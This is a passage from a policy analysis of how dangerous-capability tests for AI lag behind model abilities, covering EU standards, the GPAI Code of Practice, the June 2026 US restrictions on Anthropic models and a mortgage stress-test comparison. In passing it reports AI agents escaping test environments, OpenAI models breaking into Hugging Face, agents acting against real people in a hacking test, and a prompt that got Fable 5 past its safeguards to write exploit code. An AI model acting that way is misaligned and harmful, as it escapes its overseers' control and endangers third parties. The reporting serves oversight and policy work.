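| Subject | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | September 10, 2025 | October 30, 2025 | Adopted July 12, 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | August 27, 2025 | May 7, 2026 | Listed for January 2027 |
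| Logging (automatic records of what a system does) | February 12, 2025 | May 28, 2026 | Listed for May 2027 |
| Risk management | Not given | May 2026 | Not given |

The listed publication dates are rough. The catalogue once gave January 2027 for the quality management standard, which arrived six months earlier.

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC decided that it could publish delayed AI standards sooner by skipping the formal vote on any that had a positive enquiry result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The committee would start preparing the next version immediately and deal with comments from the enquiry there, so a standard could be published with known objections unresolved. But the quality management standard seems to have had a formal vote anyway. A later catalogue entry,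 CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, records one as closed on June 11, 2026.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee also set strict time limits for settling comments. An earlier issue (2024) reports that the committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO, although an agreement with ISO allows parallel development and adopting international texts might have saved time. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as product safety, and an international text might not have covered everything it requires.

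The delay probably matters less for dangerous capabilities than these dates suggest. A quality management standard can require a company to keep its tests up to date without naming them, so a new model doesn't make the standard obsolete. But because it names no tests, it can't be used to determine whether a model can write exploits. Bisconti and Galisai think general AI standards should set out methods and the evidence a provider must keep, and leave pass marks to separate standards for fields such as medicine. They also want standards to define what triggers a new evaluation, because models and their surroundings change after release.

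### The deadline moved because the standards were late

The Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved the law on June 16 and the Council on June 29 (Council of the EU, 2026). According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties will now apply to high-risk uses such as hiring on December 2, 2027, and to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products on August 2, 2028. These are delays of 16 months and one year, respectively.

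The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, gives late standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected. Without standards, every provider would have had to invent its own proof of compliance, and every assessor would have had to judge unfamiliar evidence. The postponement was therefore reasonable, but it meant that late voluntary standards delayed binding law. The new dates are also tight. If CEN-CENELEC publishes the logging standard in May 2027 and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with the quality management standard, providers will have about three months to adapt.

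In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, let providers use interim drafts to support a claim of compliance, and write "common specifications" itself when standards are not ready. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) adds that the Commission could send some requests to other standards bodies. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal. Even four years is far too long for a test of hacking ability, so interim drafts and common specifications would probably help more than the shorter average.

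The benefits of consensus also depend on people being able to see who took part, because outsiders who can't tell which companies' experts wrote a text have less reason to trust it, however long it took. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how open and inclusive the AI standards process was. In November she asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

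### General-purpose models have a duty but no named test

As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.

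Most leading developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is meant to help developers show that they comply, and those that do not sign it must show this in some other way. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

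The Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art. It lists methods developers can choose from, including question sets, red-teaming and studies of human uplift. Two requirements address weaknesses of fixed tests. Evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected abilities, and testers must put effort into drawing out the model's abilities comparable to that of people who might misuse it. A developer that ran only Cybench on Claude Mythos Preview would have met neither requirement.

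The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice, so the duty can become stricter without an amendment. In early May 2026, a developer might have argued that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for its best model. That argument became much weaker once ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared.

### When a developer has to test again

The Code does not rely on a single evaluation before release. Developers commit to lighter tests during development, at points they define in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. They also have to update the model's safety report if they have reason to believe that its argument for acceptable risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

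- a material change in the model's abilities, for instance because it gets new tools or more computing power to answer each question
- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- a discovery that undermines the earlier evaluations, or a material improvement in evaluation methods

The last example matters most for the evaluation lag because a developer may have to reconsider a model it has already released when a better test appears, even if the model has not changed. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before making the changed version available.

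Developers also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. They review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months. Six months is longer than the UK AI Security Institute's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking tasks, so keeping the reports current depends largely on updates triggered by events. The developer initially decides whether an event is material enough to trigger an update.

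The Act sets no date for reviewing the Code itself. It requires the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes as appropriate, particularly when new standards emerge.

### The exception for similarly safe models

A developer can do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already judged acceptable. To qualify, the new model must not create materially different risk scenarios, and it must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks. The developer must also know of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer can also skip the independent outside evaluation of that risk that is usually required.

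This compliance rule uses the relative capability assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes. It saves effort on small models and minor variants, which frees scarce evaluators for stronger ones. Its weakness is the choice of benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tied on Cybench, so on that test alone Mythos Preview would have met the score condition with Opus 4.6 as its reference, although CyberGym would have shown the difference between them.

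The other conditions should have stopped a developer from using the exception in that case. Anthropic knew from its Firefox tests that Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits. But a developer that had not run such tests would not have known of any difference, and the exception makes outsiders less likely to look for one.

### The 10²⁵ threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can calculate this total before training finishes, without testing the model's capabilities. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times as high.

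Like California's threshold, the 10²⁵ threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. For example, if the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations three years from now would be about as capable as one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ today.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a "delegated act". The Act requires it to do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. This is much quicker than developing a formal standard, though the Commission also needs time to prepare the change.

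The Commission can also designate a model below the computing-power threshold as a systemic risk without changing the threshold itself. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. Both routes allow evidence about what a model can do to override the threshold.

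A relative definition would need less updating than the EU's number, which is cruder but easier to check. Brundage and colleagues call a model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. That threshold moves automatically as models improve, but locating it requires measuring performance, which outdated benchmarks do badly.

### Who decides what counts as state of the art?

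A duty to use the best available tests keeps the law from requiring a test that everybody knows is useless. It also gives outsiders a reason to build better tests, because a good one can change what developers have to do. But people can still dispute which tests are best. The developer decides first, in its own framework and reports. The AI Office can disagree, and the EU's courts could eventually settle the question.

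The developer has an advantage in that dispute. For six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the hardest known tests of exploit-writing were probably Anthropic's own. A regulator could hardly have accused another company of ignoring tests that the company could not run. The Act's wording is a further difficulty because it requires protocols to be both standardised and state of the art. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a standard test must give similar results in independent laboratories while leaving room for techniques that change quickly. The newest tests have seldom been checked for similar results across laboratories.

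The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that size could question a developer's choice of tests but would struggle to repeat much of the testing for every leading model.

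The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said publicly that in extreme cases the Commission could use its strongest powers to restrict, withdraw or even recall models, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

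So far, the only known enforcement has been sending companies questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, described the first round in November. The AI Office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release, and it was still analysing the answers. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Regulators who are not told about all such incidents could easily miss a new ability that a developer has seen only in its own tests.

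The Commission does not seem to have ruled publicly on whether any company's tests were state of the art. It can clarify the Code without rewriting it. For example, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from its digital policy department, DG CNECT, analyses the Code's requirement that companies make particular people responsible for risk and turns the analysis into a checklist. A similar report on evaluations could explain which tests are no longer adequate for which risks, and the Commission could update it as new tests appear.

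The AI Office's authority over models still in development is also in dispute. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that OpenAI's models were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think it did not apply to the break-in. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules do not cover testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On the official's reading, a dangerous ability that a developer discovers in a properly sealed test would stay outside the Act until the model is released. The main European check before release would then be the Code, which companies sign voluntarily and which commits them to test during development.

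## How long the lag lasts and what it costs

Public tests hard enough for Claude Mythos Preview arrived within seven weeks of Anthropic's announcement, while ISO allows up to three years for a new standard. The table gives the dates for these and two other delays.

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit benchmarks | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) | Anthropic reports results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym (May 22, 2026) | 45 days |
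| Classified US hacking benchmark | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) | The executive order's deadline arrives (August 1, 2026) | 116 days |
| DualChem, the chemistry benchmark | Scale AI and the US testing centre announce their partnership (February 2025) | They publish the test (October 2026) | About 20 months |
| ISO standard on the default path | Members approve the proposal | ISO publishes the standard | Up to 36 months |

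These delays end at different stages. The 45-day delay ends when the tests exist and one company has reported results on them. The 116-day delay ends at a deadline, and the public knows only that an official called the framework finished in early August. DualChem exists, but nobody has published a score that would require action. The 36 months are a limit in ISO's procedures, not an observed delay, and the resulting standard would probably describe methods without naming a test.

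Only the two delays that begin on April 7 start from evidence of a new ability, and even that date is late, because Anthropic's staff had already been testing Mythos Preview for weeks. The red-teaming company Armadin had noticed the problem even earlier. Its co-founder, David Slater, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks "useless". Slater sells an alternative to them, so he has a reason to be harsh. But if he is right, the wait for harder public tests was between five and eight months, not 45 days.

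Four cases are also too few to give a typical lag, and they aren't representative. They come from hacking, chemistry and standards procedure, where the dates are public. The table leaves out any ability that still has no accepted test, because its lag has no end date. This omission probably makes the lag look shorter than it usually is.

### How far models improve while people wait

If a capability doubles every D months and the lag lasts L months, the capability grows during the lag by a factor of

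2^(L/D)

Four months is a reasonable round figure for D. METR's estimates for software tasks were 89 and 131 days, and the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking tasks was 4.7 months. The table also shows the result for eight months, the UK institute's estimate for hacking tasks until it revised the figure in February 2026.

| Lag | Growth if D is 4 months | Growth if D is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
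| 45 days | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 116 days | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 20 months | 32 times | 5.7 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 23 times |

The choice of D hardly matters over 45 days, but over 36 months it changes the result more than twentyfold, because D is in the exponent and any error in it compounds. An official who used the institute's figure in January 2026 to plan a standard that would take three years would have expected models to improve 23-fold before it appeared. A month later, the official would have had to revise that to about 200-fold.

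The 32-fold and 512-fold increases are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. If the best model could complete 16-hour tasks at the start, a 32-fold increase would bring it to tasks that take about three months of full-time work, and a 512-fold increase to tasks that take about four years. Nobody has a test that could confirm either, since METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It is also doubtful that a rate measured on software applies to chemistry. The best models answered 67% of DualChem's questions correctly, so that score can't double.

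Extrapolating far ahead from SCONE-bench, the smart-contract test, gives absurd results. Cheng and colleagues ran it on 12 real exploits from 2026 and added up the simulated takings. Among Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5, the total had been doubling every 0.7 months. At that rate it would grow more than fourfold in 45 days, which is believable. In 20 months, though, the $35 million that Mythos Preview took would become about $14 quadrillion, far more than everything in the world is worth. Cheng and colleagues expect the growth to level off eventually. On this version of the test it may have to do so soon, because Mythos Preview already exploited every contract.

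The formula can also underestimate growth over short periods. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two months before the announcement of Mythos Preview. With a four-month doubling time, growth over two months would be 1.4 times, but Mythos Preview had ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. The doubling times describe the length of tasks, and the ability to write exploits can grow much more suddenly.

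### What an outdated test does to a decision

A lag does harm when somebody relies on the outdated test. The amount of harm depends on how often the test clears dangerous models and how often it flags safe ones.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A current test misses 10% of the dangerous models, and an outdated test, which no longer covers the ability that matters, misses 80%. Both clear 90% of the safe models. A saturated test, on which nearly every new model succeeds, flags all of the dangerous models but also 90% of the safe ones.

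| Test | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3 of 30 | 63 of 70 | 3/66 = 4.5% | 27/34 = 79% |
| Outdated | 24 of 30 | 63 of 70 | 24/87 = 28% | 6/13 = 46% |
| Saturated | 0 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 0% | 30/93 = 32% |

Before any test, the chance that a model is dangerous is 30%. If the model passes the current test, that chance falls to 4.5%, but if it passes the outdated test, the chance falls only to 28%. The two reports could look identical. An official who assumes that the outdated test still misses only 10% of dangerous models will believe that the risk is about a sixth of what it is.

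If developers release every model that a test clears and restrict every model that it flags, the current test leads to 3 unsafe releases and 7 needless restrictions per 100 models. The outdated test leads to 24 unsafe releases and the same 7 needless restrictions. The saturated test leads to no unsafe releases but 63 needless restrictions, which is hardly better than restricting every model without testing. On these numbers, the outdated test does more harm than the saturated one if an unsafe release is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a needless restriction. That seems very likely for a model that could help with mass-casualty weapons, but it may not be true for one that might make routine bug-hunting a little easier.

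Running an outdated test can also be a waste of effort. Suppose restricting a model does 10% as much harm as it would prevent if the model were dangerous, so a developer should restrict any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. The current test leaves that chance at 4.5% or 79%, so its result determines whether the developer should restrict the model. The outdated test leaves it at 28% or 46%, so the developer should restrict the model either way and could have skipped the test. The wasted effort is small when a computer runs the test overnight, but it is serious for an outside evaluator that has the model for only four days.

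(All the percentages are invented. Nobody knows the true miss rate of any test of dangerous abilities, and developers usually combine several tests, each of which may have gone out of date in a different way.)

The fourth cost, which isn't in the table, is that when no accepted test gives a usable answer, somebody still has to decide and may rely on whatever evidence is available. The US government made such a decision in June 2026.

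### The June 2026 restrictions on Mythos and Fable

On June 9, a week after President Trump signed the order on AI testing, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it for defensive work. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either version to any foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

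The trigger seems to have been a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Two people familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026) that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, brought up the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject.

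The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to officials that the bypass was narrow. A person familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) relays a different account from the White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. In both accounts, Amodei thought the finding was minor and the officials disagreed.

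Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern and that the only evidence for it had been verbal. Reuters and Bloomberg then saw the letter and described it differently, in stories carried by The Straits Times. The Reuters story, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. The Bloomberg story, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. The letter probably named a type of risk, as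 those laws require, without explaining why these models posed it.

The Amazon report was weak evidence of danger because the bypass apparently gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight of the other models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the findings, rejected the word "jailbreak" and considered the prompts ordinary defensive work.

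Anthropic is an interested party, and it showed Moussouris the report. But anyone who has the report can repeat the comparison with weaker models, and Amazon and the government had two weeks to dispute it during the joint review. The report showed that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, which is a fair reason to look for worse failures, but it didn't show that any existed. In thousands of hours of red-teaming before the release, no one, including the US government and the UK institute, had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

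Officials may have had other reasons. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards can't explain why they also restricted Mythos 5, which already lacked many of those safeguards. Worry about foreign access explains this better. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported such a worry and added that China might try to copy the model by distillation, or training another model on its answers. The administration does not seem to have published evidence that this was happening. Based on public information, the restriction of Fable 5 looks excessive, and the restriction of Mythos 5 is hard to judge.

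The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during everyday coding, so some disruption continued after the controls ended. Businesses had faced disruption from the start. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to search their internal tools for any that called the two models, because even firms with only American staff could lose service.

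The way officials reached the decision may have done more lasting damage than the 18 days did. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, officials reversed themselves within three days because of one report. CAISI, the testing centre, played only a minor part. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, but one official told The Information that other companies were unlikely to face restrictions like Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) blames the reactive approach of both the government and the industry.

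Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected developers to respond to ad hoc decisions by keeping more models to themselves and telling the government less about possible weaknesses. If he is right, such decisions lengthen the lag, because nobody outside a company can start building a test for an ability the company has not disclosed.

The classified benchmark was due 50 days after the restrictions began. Even if it had been ready, it might not have settled the dispute, because it measures what a model can do, and the dispute was about how much of that ability users could access despite the safeguards. No accepted scale for this existed in June. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone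 can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can discover it. The Amazon finding would have scored very low on how far it took the user beyond existing tools.

### A stress test that nobody updated

The June episode gives some idea of the harm a needless restriction does. In AI, nobody can count the harm from the opposite mistake, when a test fails to detect an ability. Researchers could measure the harm from this kind of mistake in one case in finance.

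Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies created by the US government that buy and guarantee home loans. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law created their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which had to base a capital requirement on a stress test, a calculation of whether a company could survive ten bad years. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test. When it came into force in 2002, people called it state of the art, and three prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had almost no risk of insolvency.

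Both companies comfortably passed the test in every quarter for six years, apart from a near miss by Fannie Mae in 2003 that emerged when it corrected its accounts. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) explain what went wrong with the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which were about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. The researchers ran this model with the actual path of house prices and interest rates, to rule out errors in forecasting the crash. Actual defaults during the crisis were still four to five times as high as the model predicted.

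Lending had changed, and the old numbers were out of date. In the data from before 2000, a borrower who had financed more than 90% of a home's price was about four times as likely to default as one who had financed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the first borrower was 16 times as likely to default.

Frame and colleagues then refitted the same equations every quarter, using the previous seven years of data. This halved the forecasting errors after 2006. In another version they added information that OFHEO's model lacked, including credit scores, local unemployment and county house prices. They ran OFHEO's stress scenario through each version to see when predicted losses would first exceed 0.45% of the loans, the minimum capital that the law already required for guarantees.

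| Version of the model | Predicted losses first exceed 0.45% | Predicted losses at the time of the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Original, never refitted | Third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed | 0.51% |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Refitted, with added information | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

Routine updating would have given the regulator nine extra months of warning, and a better model would have given 15 extra months. If the scenario had used the actual fall in house prices, the best version would have given warning about two years before the takeover. That result depends on hindsight, because few people in 2006 expected so large a fall.

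Even a well-maintained test would have covered only loans that the companies already held, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. To act on the warning, the companies would have had to raise a great deal of money quickly or lend less, which could have made the housing crash worse. So it would be wrong to attribute the whole $187.5 billion to the outdated test.

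OFHEO left the model alone for reasons familiar from AI standards. The law required public consultation on the rule and a test specific enough for anyone to reproduce. OFHEO therefore published every equation and number, and would have had to repeat the whole process to make a significant change. It also had good reason to fear the companies, because they spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007 and Congress set OFHEO's budget every year. According to Frame and colleagues, publication also let the companies see exactly which risks the model captured, so they could take on others. An AI developer can similarly train a model towards a public benchmark.

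The comparison with AI fails in three ways, though. Mortgages produce millions of outcomes, so a regulator can check its predictions every quarter, whereas dangerous AI abilities have produced few known disasters to check a test against. OFHEO could have repaired most of its model by feeding new data into old equations, but an outdated hacking benchmark needs new tasks, which take experts time and money to write. The mortgage model also went wrong over years, while AI benchmarks can go wrong in months. The first two differences make an AI test harder to keep current than OFHEO's was, and the third makes neglect more dangerous. The case is good evidence that a test can keep producing reassuring results long after it has stopped measuring safety, but we can't use it to estimate how large the errors in AI tests are.

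### The case for keeping an old standard

There are nevertheless good reasons to defer to an established test, even one with known faults.

One reason is that results need to be comparable over time. The UK institute could tell that models' hacking ability was growing faster than it had thought only because it kept giving them similar timed tasks. Changing a test, as Epoch AI did when it corrected FrontierMath, weakens such comparisons.

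Established rules are also predictable. In 1999 OFHEO's acting director told Congress that its model "can't be a black box", because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to be able to work out how much capital they would need. In June 2026 Anthropic similarly accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. Developers and their customers could not have prepared for a finding that reached the White House during a call about something else. When the test is known in advance, developers can prepare for it and design safeguards around it, and customers can judge how far to rely on a new model.

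Finally, a fixed standard protects against developers changing a test to suit themselves. Anthropic loosened the warning threshold in its virology trial, and outsiders could see this only because the old number was on record. OFHEO's frozen model may have had the same advantage. If the regulator could have revised the test every quarter, companies with that much political power might well have pushed it to make the test easier.

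New evidence can also be less impressive than it first looks. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits used the same two flaws, and eight other models could write the demonstration in the Amazon report. An official who dropped the established measure after every alarming result would sometimes be right, as with Mythos Preview, and sometimes wrong, as the restriction of Fable 5 appears to have been.

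These are strong arguments for continuing to run an old test and publish its results, and for making its threshold hard to loosen. They are much weaker arguments for relying on an old test to decide that a model can be released. The UK institute can compare models on its timed tasks without treating a low score as proof of safety. A developer can know in advance how officials will use a test result even if the tasks change every few months. The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was predictable, but its results were wrong about whether they would survive.

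Whether it is reasonable to keep using an old test depends on how long the lag lasts and what danger the test is meant to guard against. Waiting 45 days for a better exploit benchmark is tolerable if the developer restricts the model in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Relying on an old test for 20 months is much harder to defend when the danger is a chemical weapon, even if models improve far less than 32-fold in that period.

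## Ways to shorten the lag or allow for it

Some remedies would shorten the lag by speeding up how findings are disclosed or how new tests are built and adopted. Others accept the delay and make people act sooner. For example, a developer can restrict a model while others build a better test, which limits the harm the lag does but doesn't shorten it.

| Remedy | Stage it affects | Status in late 2026 |
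|---|---|---|
| Early confidential sharing | Disclosure | Some developers voluntarily give evaluators early access to models; a duty to share findings is a proposal |
| Permanent public test-building teams | Construction | In use, mainly in the UK; proposals would expand them |
| Tests built from unsolved problems | Construction | In use in mathematics and software security |
| Process standards with an updatable annex | Adoption | Process rules are in use; the annex is a proposal |
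| Insurance conditions | Adoption | Proposal |
| Safety margins | Use in a decision | Developers use rough versions; the calculated version is a proposal |
| Expiry dates and retesting triggers | Use in a decision | Triggers are in use; automatic expiry is a proposal |

### Telling evaluators before the public

When a developer's staff see a worrying new ability, they could send an outside evaluator a confidential note describing what the model did, with what tools and how often. The evaluator could then start building a test before the developer published anything. If the builders of the two exploit benchmarks had learned of Claude Mythos Preview's abilities four weeks before Anthropic announced them, and had worked at the same speed, public results would have followed the announcement by 17 days instead of 45. (The real saving might have been smaller, because Anthropic researchers contributed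 to ExploitGym and may already have known.)

Existing arrangements mostly cover access to models, and they are fragile. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill. AISI said in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October the UK's AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he would not promise that this access was permanent.

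Parliament could make access to models compulsory. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers over model access and the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in regulation. Filling these gaps would not necessarily reveal a problem that staff had found in their own tests if no incident had occurred. Governments are also planning to share more information with each other. A UK–Canada agreement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, provides for sensitive reports to pass through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but one of the governments has to learn of the problem first.

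The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic gave developers a good reason to keep quiet about their red-teaming findings. A developer might share more if its notes went to test builders who had no power to restrict models, under an agreement about what they would pass on. The agreement would need an exception for imminent dangers, which an evaluator could hardly keep secret. Leaving working exploits out of the notes would limit the damage from a leak.

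A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of each note, as Anthropic did with its unpublished reports of software flaws. Once the developer released the notes, researchers would have much better data on how long the lag lasts.

### Public teams that keep building tests

A permanent team can start building a new test as soon as it learns of an ability, because it already has staff, computers and secure premises. In section two's example, a new suite's longest tasks are eight times as long as the best model's time horizon. If that horizon doubles every four months, models catch up in a year. A team that takes six months to build the suite gets six months of use from it, while a team that takes two months gets ten.

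Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend paying for this kind of work outside the AI companies. They want evaluators to write new tests continuously and keep some of them private, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Their employer, the research organisation RAND, has an interest in the proposal, since they name it among the bodies that already do some of this work. (Language models did most of the drafting, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

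AISI is the best evidence that a public team can build its own evaluations. It has built its own hacking tests and released much of its software for others to use. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook, which it describes as a guide for anyone building evaluation capability, from a single researcher to a new institute. Its free tool optstop continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, which could help an evaluator that has a model for only four days. AISI gains influence when others adopt its methods, but users can inspect and change the code. The larger limitation is that the software doesn't supply hard tasks. AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations in November 2024, which suggests it needed outside help creating such tasks.

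Publishing the tasks as well would let developers train on them. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale AI has a commercial interest here because it builds such tests, but leaks from public benchmarks support his claim. A public body can avoid most of the problem by publishing its software and keeping its tasks private.

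But relying on one public institute is risky. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and resumed most of its work only around the end of September, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. A pause at one institute would matter less if several countries had similarly strong teams, but the American centre has a fraction of AISI's budget and stopped publishing regular reports in June.

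### Problems that nobody has solved

Test builders can also use real problems that nobody has solved, as Epoch AI does in *FrontierMath Erdős* and Anthropic did when it had Mythos Preview look for unreported software flaws. These tests need no answer key, but they need a reliable way to check a solution, such as a computer proof checker or a secret that only a working exploit can retrieve.

Each problem is a clean test only until its solution is published. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős conjectures, or 3%. Once Epoch AI publishes those solutions, only 66 will remain as a clean test. Those 66 are probably harder on average, since models tend to solve the easier problems first. A later model that solves two of them has therefore probably done better than GPT-6 Astra, although the scores are about the same.

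Testers can get one fair comparison by running all the current models on the same problems before publishing any solutions. Delaying publication does little harm in mathematics, but with software flaws it leaves users exposed during testing, so testers could justify only a short delay.

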